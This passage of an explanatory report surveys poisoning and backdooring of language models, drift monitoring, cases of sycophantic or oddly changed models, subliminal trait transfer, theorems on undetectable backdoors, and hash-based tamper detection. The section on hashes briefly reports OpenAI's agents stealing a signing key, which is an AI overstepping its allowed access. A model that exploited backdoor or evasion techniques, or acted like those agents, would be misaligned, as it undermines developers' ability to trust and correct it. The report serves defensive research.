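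Normal behaviour is weak evidence that a model's training data is clean. The 100 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment had no measurable effect, but they were still in the dataset, and a later training run could include them along with other poisoned documents. An effect can also appear late. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor hardly worked after pre-training and became reliable only when clean fine-tuning taught the model the right format.

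### How developers monitor drift

The basic method is to give each new version the same prompts as the previous version, under the same settings, and compare the results. Most systems choose words partly at random, so a sensible first step is to run the old version twice and see how much its scores vary.

Small changes take a lot of prompts to detect. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to 2% of prompts and the developer wants to notice if this rises to 3%. A standard formula gives the number of prompts needed for each version:

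*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.02 and *p*₂ is 0.03. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed (5% significance). Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% (80% power). The result is 7.85 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 prompts per version. Detecting a smaller rise, to 2.5%, would take about 13,800 prompts per version.

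The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces the number, because the versions tend to fail on many of the same ones.

An edit that affects one subject barely changes a model's overall test score or its loss. If one test prompt in a thousand concerns an edited fact and the model gets all of those wrong, an overall error rate of 2% rises to about 2.1%. Detecting that rise would take roughly 330,000 prompts.

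Running more test prompts may not help a developer find a backdoor at all. If the trigger is a made-up word that no test prompt contains, the backdoor won't change any score, whether the developer runs 3,800 prompts or 3.8 million. An ordinary phrase that appears in one prompt in 10,000 is easier to find, but a set of 3,800 would still miss it about 68% of the time. If the phrase did appear, the developer would see one odd answer among thousands.

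Some changes do not make answers right or wrong, so developers also compare distributions, for example of reply length, topic or refusals. A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The developer sorts the outputs into categories and calculates:

PSI = Σ (*b* − *a*) × ln(*b*/*a*)

In each category, *a* is the old version's share of outputs and *b* is the new version's, and Σ means adding up the results. The index is zero if the shares are identical. Take an assistant whose refusals rise from 3% to 7%:

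| Type of reply | Old version | New version | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 90% | 85% | 0.003 |
| Partial answer | 7% | 8% | 0.001 |
| Refusal | 3% | 7% | 0.034 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.038 |

A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. The PSI here is 0.038, which counts as stable even though refusals have more than doubled, so developers need to look at the separate categories as well as the total. The rule also ignores sample size. With 1,000 replies from each version, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.004, so 0.038 is almost certainly a real change.

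Data drift can also change the distribution of live replies, so the developer can calculate the same index for the incoming prompts to see whether they have changed. Fixed test prompts avoid this problem, but they cover only what somebody thought to include.

User reports cover many more situations than tests do, including ones no test designer imagined, and they cost the company nothing to collect. But they are unsystematic, and people complain about models that haven't changed. Recent cases at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that developers still depend heavily on user reports.

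### Faults and updates that changed behaviour

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. They became more frequent, and by the end of the month the company had opened an investigation, which found three overlapping faults in the software and machines that served the models.

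The first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the fault more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16%. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people had problems for a long time while others noticed nothing.

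A second fault, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The third fault was a bug in a compiler, which translates code for the chips. It sometimes made the system drop the most probable next token. The bug's effect could depend on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

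An outside observer could easily have mistaken the third fault for a backdoor, because it produced bad behaviour only under obscure conditions. The second might have looked like the result of poisoned training data. Anthropic attributes all three faults to its infrastructure, and none of them required a change to the weights.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Detailed user reports helped engineers isolate the faults. The company promised to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the live systems, where they could catch a routing error.

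Similar complaints in early 2026 concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes to products built around the models. In March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning, which made the tool faster, but it seemed less intelligent to users. Later that month, Anthropic tried to save time by deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. In April, the company added a line to the system prompt telling the model to be brief, which made its coding worse.

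At first, neither the company's tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing, and two unrelated internal experiments helped to hide it. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. They identified the system prompt's effect by removing one line at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks completed, detecting it would take about 3,800 tasks per version by the formula above, and many coding benchmarks have only a few hundred.

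InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 uses of tools such as file editors. She found that the system had shifted from researching problems first towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything she reported, but the symptoms match closely. Her analysis could show that behaviour had changed and roughly how, but not what the company had changed internally.

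Innocent mistakes can also alter what a model learns. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the results of standard tests had looked good, and that the few users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

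By 27 April, OpenAI had seen from early usage that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. The next day it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It initially judged that the trouble came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the new reward may have weakened the main reward that had kept flattery under control.

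That explanation is plausible, though OpenAI did not publish a test of each change on its own. Its account contains no sign that anyone abused the rating buttons, as spammers did with Gmail's, but the flattering replies would have looked the same if someone had.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, a change that took OpenAI several model versions to understand. The increase was found in a check of the model's verbal habits, not through a failed test. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of the word asked colleagues to include it in the check.

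OpenAI found the cause after the habit of mentioning goblins became more obvious in GPT-5.4. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. The company then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others for the same task, and found that the reward for being nerdy had favoured the former in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The habit had also spread to replies without the Nerdy setting, even though training had never rewarded it there.

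In all these cases, engineers eventually linked the behaviour to a change their own company had made. An intruder's change would not normally appear in the list of updates, and a company that ships updates every week can always find a recent one to blame. If an innocent update fits the timing, investigators may stop before they find the tampering. Reversing only the suspected update is a better test than timing alone, because if the behaviour continues, the update was probably not the whole cause. Restoring an entire earlier version is less informative, since it could also remove an intruder's change.

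### Narrow training data can have broad effects

The goblins spread from one personality to the whole model. In experiments with much more serious effects, training a model on one subject has changed its behaviour on others. The first symptom of contamination may therefore have no obvious connection with the data that caused it.

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied insecure code without a warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

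The broad misbehaviour mostly disappeared when the team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. One explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of character, and that training on secretly harmful code strengthens a bad one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this. It reports a small set of internal directions shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning prevented the broad misbehaviour, and adding them to an untouched model produced it.

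An attacker who only wants a model to write insecure code might also make it rude or cruel in ordinary conversation, which could expose the attack. But mixing in normal training data tends to hide these signs. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they used the system prompt to request answers as Python strings, the figure rose to 22.3%.

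Training on recipes gave a similar result. In one training set, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness.

Both models behaved as if they had been given a backdoor, though nobody had designed one in either experiment. The same can happen when a developer tries to repair a model by adding good examples. After further training on as many as 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, models that had learned from insecure code could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. Dubiński and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course material, which had seemed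 safe, gave misaligned answers when questions contained cues from that training.

These shares are large. Even 5% insecure code, the lowest share the paper highlights, would be realistic mainly for someone with write access to a small fine-tuning dataset.

Training data does not have to be harmful to change a model's behaviour beyond the subjects it covers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible and passed content moderation. The model's opinions moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects the data did not mention. When asked open questions about groups of people, the fine-tuned model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Fine-tuning on left-leaning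 answers to the same questions moved the model's opinions to the left.

Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed within one percentage point of the original. The shift also appeared in multiple-choice tests that did not rely on another model's judgement. A reviewer might have disagreed with opinions in the 200 answers, but would have found nothing that looked like an attack. Even a deliberately balanced set of economics answers moved the model to the right, so a developer could cause such a shift by accident.

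*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that training a model to use outdated names for birds made it answer unrelated questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century. The researchers also built an "inductive backdoor", in which the model infers both the trigger and the bad behaviour from data that contains neither. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator.

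The training data for an ordinary backdoor pairs the trigger with the attacker's chosen output, and a search might find those examples. The data for an inductive backdoor contains no such pairs, but the attack works only if the model already knows a suitable story, which limits what an attacker can choose. A test would probably have to involve that story to reveal the backdoor.

These broad effects are hard to measure. Most studies use a small set of questions, often fewer than ten, and ask another model to score the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the result can change with the questions, the judge or the cutoff score for misalignment. Scores can also fail to distinguish malice from a loss of ability. They assembled 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy,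 and fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment.

For 12 of the datasets, comparison models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed. This is good evidence that the bad answers caused the effect, rather than fine-tuning in general. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, so a developer who tracked only that rate could miss a shift from one kind of harm to another.

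### How contamination can spread to later models

Developers often train new models partly on text written by older ones. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before the company understood why its models used these words. GPT-5.5 used them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI had already withdrawn the Nerdy personality and GPT-5.5 never had it. A search for "goblin" could find the contaminated examples, but other traits may pass between models without being visible in the data.

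Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it did before the fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that other researchers have also transferred backdoors this way, which would matter more to an intruder than transferring a preference for an animal.

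Cloud and colleagues explained the effect mathematically for a teacher and student that start with the same weights, *w*. If acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights to *w* + *d*, where *d* is small, then on any prompt the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between their outputs, one small step changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of that step with *d* is a positive multiple of |*Jd*|², which is never negative, so the step does not move the student's weights in the direction opposite to the teacher's change.

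Imitating the teacher cannot push the student in the opposite direction from *d*, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts with different weights, its *J* is different and the guarantee no longer holds. This fits the original experiments, in which independently initialised models did not pass on traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, two families of open models.

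Shared starting weights make transfer much stronger but do not seem to be essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many pairs of small models under many training settings and counted how often a student's preference ended up stronger than every control student's.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
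|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The counts were far higher than chance would produce, so weak transfer between different models occurs. But most such runs failed, and those that succeeded usually had a small effect. Tang and colleagues were looking for any combination that worked, so their result is compatible with other teams finding nothing in a few attempts.

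Researchers also disagree about how much the training method matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer depended on adapter size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so Nief and colleagues' title is probably too strong.

The results can also depend heavily on the prompts used in training and testing. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in its training. With no system prompt, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. A developer who tested the student under a different prompt could easily have concluded that it had inherited nothing.

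It is not fully clear what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that it depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or rewording the text destroyed the effect in earlier experiments. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only their overall frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference. OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36% as much. How well scrambling suspicious data works may therefore depend on the model.

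Transfer could be more reliable with a common method of training smaller models, in which the student writes text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the teacher's chosen words. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed on preferences more consistently and with less training, even when they removed text that mentioned the animal. The teacher's probabilities for animal words carried much of the trait, so part of it was fairly visible.

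Developers often build several models from the same base, the condition that most favours subliminal learning. If an intruder corrupted one of these models and the developer used it to generate training data for the others, the corruption might spread to them without the intruder touching their weights or training files. No one has reported this happening after a break-in, and most of the experiments concern harmless preferences in small models. Still, removing every visible mention of a trait from the data does not guarantee that the next model won't acquire it. A developer that returns to an earlier version of a corrupted model also has to trace the data that the corrupted version produced and the models trained on that data.

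## Mathematical limits on resisting and detecting corruption

Experiments can show whether a particular attack works on a particular model, but not whether a better training method could resist all poisoning or a better test could find every backdoor. Theorems can settle such questions, but only under stated assumptions, most of which describe simpler systems than language models.

### How much malicious data a learner can tolerate

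Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analysed a learner that uses labelled examples to sort inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. An adversary supplies a share of the examples and can put any label on any input. It also has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that if the adversary's share is at least *e*/(1 + *e*), no learner can guarantee an error rate below *e*. Guaranteeing less than 1% error therefore requires the adversary's share to be below 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%.

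The proof uses two possible rules that the adversary can make look identical. Suppose invoices are spam and newsletters are legitimate, but the learner knows only that one kind is spam and the other is legitimate. The learner receives 10,000 genuine spam messages, including 100 invoices, and 10,000 legitimate ones, including 100 newsletters. The adversary adds 100 newsletters labelled as spam and 100 invoices labelled as legitimate. These 200 messages make up 0.99% of the total.

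The learner now has 100 invoices and 100 newsletters under each label. It would have received the same data if newsletters had been the spam and the adversary had done the reverse. However it classifies the two kinds of mail, it will misclassify 1% of the spam or 1% of the legitimate mail in at least one of these two cases. More data does not help if the adversary's share stays the same.

The bound applies to almost any useful set of rules, because the set only needs to contain two that conflict in this way. It depends heavily on the errors being malicious. If they are random mistakes in the labels, then for some sets of rules learners can cope with nearly half the labels being wrong.

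Learning also takes more examples as the adversary's share approaches the limit from below. According to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, part of the number of examples needed grows with *e*/Δ², where Δ is the distance between the adversary's share and the limit. Reducing that distance to a tenth therefore multiplies that part by 100.

In Souly and colleagues' experiment, poison made up only 0.00016% of the largest dataset, about 6,000 times less than 0.99%. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the average error on ordinary inputs. If a trigger appears in one in a million inputs and the model gets every such input wrong, its error rate rises by only 0.0001 percentage points. A learner could easily meet a 1% error target with such a backdoor.

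Kearns and Li note that a learner may ignore very rare inputs because they add little error. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that classic work, including Kearns and Li's, considered only adversaries who want to raise the overall error rate, not those who target particular inputs. A developer who keeps bad data well below the bound therefore has no assurance against backdoors.

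### Voting among models trained on separate data

A different kind of theorem guarantees that a particular answer will not change under a limited amount of poisoning. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding or deleting one example does not move any others. The change therefore affects only one model and at most one vote.

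Suppose 100 models classify an image, and 70 vote for "cat" and 30 for "dog". If an attacker switches 19 votes from cat to dog, cat still wins by 51 to 49, but a 20th switch ties the vote. The answer is therefore guaranteed to survive any 19 additions or deletions, or 20 if the tie-breaking rule favours cat. Altering an example counts as deleting the old version and adding a new one, which may belong to a different part, so one alteration can switch two votes. The guarantee covers only nine alterations, or ten if the tie-breaking rule favours cat.

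The guarantee does not require the original data to be clean, and it rests on the worst-case assumption that a single bad example gives the attacker complete control of one model's vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not have worked without the poisoned data.

The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. The last column gives the number of additions or deletions after which at least half the test images were still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

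| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None, as fewer than half were correct |

On the easy task, using more models strengthened the guarantee and lowered accuracy only slightly. On the harder task, using more models made them so inaccurate that the guarantee got weaker. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, no defence can do better than this kind of voting by more than a constant factor.

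The drawbacks would be severe for a large language model. Dividing Olmo 3's pre-training mix of about 6 trillion tokens among 100 models would leave each with 60 billion. For a model with 32 billion weights, that is about two tokens per weight, a tenth of the usual rule of thumb. Training would take roughly the same total computation, but every answer would require running 100 models. Even if all 100 agreed, their vote would be guaranteed to withstand at most 50 added documents, compared with the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor. A guarantee against 250 would require about 500 models in full agreement.

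With text, unlike image labels, an attacker who changes the first token of an answer may also change every later token, so a separate guarantee for each token is not enough. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore separates two guarantees. Stability means that no token can change, while validity means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output, although harmless rewording is possible.

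Validity is often easier to guarantee. In a vote of 70 to 30, an attacker needs to switch 20 votes to tie the second choice with the first, but 35 to tie a harmful token that no model voted for with the first choice.

Ghitu and Wicker applied their method to post-training, where the datasets are much smaller. They could guarantee that some of an agent's tool commands were valid when an attacker had changed up to 0.5% of the data. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Running many models makes the system slow to respond, which they still regard as an unsolved problem.

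All these guarantees assume that the attacker can change only the data, so they do not cover an intruder who edits the trained models, the training code or the program that counts the votes. An intruder who can add half a million documents, as Hu and colleagues did in their experiment, would also exceed any limit that a practical number of models could guarantee.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

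In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the attacker is the company that trains the model. A bank hires the company to build a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The classifier passes the bank's tests, but the company has kept a secret key. With the key, it can tell any applicant how to change a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to get the loan approved.

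The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, the method used to verify who published a piece of software. The company adds a check that reverses the decision if the small details of the application contain a valid signature. Only someone with the key can produce valid signatures, so a tester who can only submit applications has practically no chance of finding one. If a valid signature were a particular string of 128 bits, a billion random attempts would have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of hitting it. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications cannot produce a new one.

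This guarantee depends on digital signatures being secure, which is unproven, although much of internet security relies on it. It also applies only to testers who cannot look inside the model. An expert who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

The second construction withstands inspection of the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed data and training method but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers with which training starts. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard. One of these is the planted clique problem, which resembles finding a hidden group of people who all know one another in a huge network where acquaintances are otherwise random.

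The proof covers only two simple types of model: random Fourier features, which fit a linear rule to randomly chosen waves, and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also found that the backdoor in the first type gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the model.

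Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks, with a guarantee that even a tester with unlimited computing power would have only a slight chance of telling the two kinds of model apart. The key lets its owner find, for any input, a different one that gives nearly the same output. But ordinary language models are not built the way this method requires, with a first layer of random numbers that training never changes and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

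Proofs that backdoors can be undetectable do exist for language models, but they use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that its code reveals almost nothing beyond what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these constructions far from practical, partly because even the honest models would have to contain scrambled programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor method for modern image models that defeated the tests its authors tried. The paper does not prove that the method is undetectable, since a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

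No theorem shows that a backdoor in a normally trained language model is undetectable. The existing theorems concern whether a corrupted model can be distinguished from an uncorrupted one that the same kind of training might have produced. They don't mean that an intruder could hide a change to a finished model from every check, since a company with a trusted copy of the weights can compare the two files.

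Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a customer without such a copy supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer used them correctly. Producing that proof would take considerably more computing than the training.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it, and compares them to washing one's hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. The methods build on an older idea for correcting faulty programs.

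A program might add and subtract numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, but give wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, including 27 + 58. To find that sum, the user picks a random number, say 40, and has the program calculate 27 + 40 = 67, 58 − 40 = 18, and then 67 + 18 = 85. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time. The user repeats the process with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. After about 100 repetitions, the chance of error is around 1% at most.

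This works because addition has a known structure, which lets the user replace one suspicious question with several random ones. The same paper proves similar results for models that predict quantities close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for some simple yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees. The defender does not have to trust or inspect the model, but has to know that the correct answers have the right structure. The paper also proves that no such method can work for every kind of data. It describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real models.

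Nobody knows of a comparable structure for correct answers to open questions. A developer cannot rewrite a request for medical advice as several unrelated requests and add up the replies. A developer can more easily add small random changes to the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that this can neutralise some backdoors if the defender knows how far a doctored input can differ from the original. However, an attacker who knows what changes the defender will make can design a backdoor that survives them.

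A defender could instead try to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an attacker who must make a model fail on a randomly chosen input while almost never changing its other answers. The defender uses the model's answers to other inputs to predict the correct answer for a suspicious input, and rejects that input if the model's actual answer differs.

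They proved that this is possible whenever an efficient method can learn the kind of function the model computes. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size. The result does not show whether language models trained in practice are closer to the first case or the second. An attacker who can choose the trigger is also stronger than the one in the theorem.

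### Intruders who can only poison data

Most intruders would not build a model around a cryptographic scheme. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an intruder who acts only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot make the rule behind a trigger impossible to reconstruct. For a language model, the labels are the responses paired with each prompt. If training teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attack fails because the attacker's model does not learn it either.

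Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule activated the backdoor when the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Under this rule, both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's had memorised many of their training examples.

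The theorem does not cover an intruder who edits the weights, controls the random numbers used in training, or designs the poisoned inputs around a secret key. Kaneko cites earlier work that wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. An intruder with write access to a checkpoint may therefore be able to conceal corruption in a way that is impossible for one who controls only the labels.

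Even against ordinary poisoning, the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, and the theorem does not help with that. Kaneko obtained usable examples with an existing search method when the trigger required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but the method usually failed with ten. Kaneko also had the advantage of knowing exactly what the corrupted model would output, which an investigator might not know after a real break-in.

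## Finding tampering from hashes, signatures and logs

A developer with a reliable record of a file can detect a change to it without knowing what the change does, guessing a trigger or prompting the model. But the record has to exist before the intrusion, and the intruder must not be able to rewrite it.

### Checking files against a signed list

The developer hashes each file when accepting it. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same number.

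The developer uses a private key to sign a list of the file names and their hashes. Anyone with the linked public key can check the signature. An intruder might alter both a data file and its entry in the list, but could not produce a valid signature for the new list without the private key.

The signed list belongs on a separate system where entries can be added but not edited or deleted. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies, recommends such an append-only ledger. Each entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that if an old entry is changed, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder with full control of the system could recalculate all the hashes, so someone else should keep a copy of the latest one.

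Before each use, software hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. If the check fails, the NSA guidance advises the developer to abort the training run and audit the whole database. One check at the start is not enough for a long run. Olmo 3's pre-training took about 47 days, which would give an intruder weeks to change a file that the run had not yet read. Checking each file as the training software loads it removes most of this risk.

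Hashing takes too little computing time to justify skipping the check. If a machine hashes one gigabyte a second, it can hash Olmo's 23.7 terabytes of pre-training data in about six and a half hours, and 20 such machines can do it in about 20 minutes. The same list of hashes can also cover training code, checkpoints and the finished weights.

A hash shows that a file has changed, but not who changed it. To record who did, the storage system has to log the account, machine, time and new file hash for every write, and send the log where those accounts cannot edit it.

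Suppose a developer accepts 10,000 files of preference data on 1 March and records their hashes. All the hashes match before a training run starts on 5 April. Before another run on 19 April, all match except the hash for file 4,182. The log shows one write to that file since the previous check, at 02:14 on 12 April, from a labelling contractor's account. A comparison with the backup shows that someone has reversed 300 preferences. The change did not affect the model from the first run, because its training ended on 6 April.

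The account is only a lead, since somebody may have stolen the contractor's password. The investigators would next check where the login came from and what else the account wrote. If the log showed no write to file 4,182, they would have a more serious problem, because someone would have bypassed the storage system or edited its log.

### What a matching hash leaves open

Hash checks will not catch material that was already bad when the developer accepted it, such as preferences that an intruder had reversed at the contractor, because the hash on the list was computed from the bad material.

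An intruder who steals the private key can sign a new list, and OpenAI's agents stole a signing key in 2026. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces the risk by issuing certificates that last only long enough to sign one model. It also records each signature in a log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, this helps stop a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. The log helps only if somebody checks it for signatures the company did not expect.

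Tampering is harder to detect when an insider has permission to change the data, because the new hash, signature and log entry are all genuine. The NSA guidance advises that whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision. Investigators who suspect tampering can then see who made the change, but a valid signature does not show whether the change was honest. If a second person had to approve each change, the insider would at least have to deceive or recruit a colleague.

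The check also misses changes made in memory after the file has loaded, as in the Stealthium experiment.

These methods depend on records that many organisations lack. Legal 500's article on compromised models warns that logs and file checks are little help if the system never generated reliable forensic records. If a company first hashes its data after a break-in, the hashes can only reveal changes made after that point.

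### Web data that changes after listing

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, because the images would take too much space or their owners hold the copyright. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could exploit this delay by buying expired domains and putting different images at the listed addresses. The paper called this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the later user see different data.

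Researchers studied ten datasets and found that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each for no more than $60 a year. They bought some expired domains and, without serving any poisoned images, recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of a dataset of about 400 million images. Replacing 1,000 of these images, or 0.00025%, made a model trained on that copy misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

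If the list includes a hash of each original image, the download program can discard any image that no longer matches. This stops split-view poisoning completely if the maintainer is honest and hashed the image before the attack. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets published SHA-256 hashes, and the team added an optional check to the most popular download program. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

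Published hashes reveal tampering only if someone checks them. Two older collections of face images had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection verified them.

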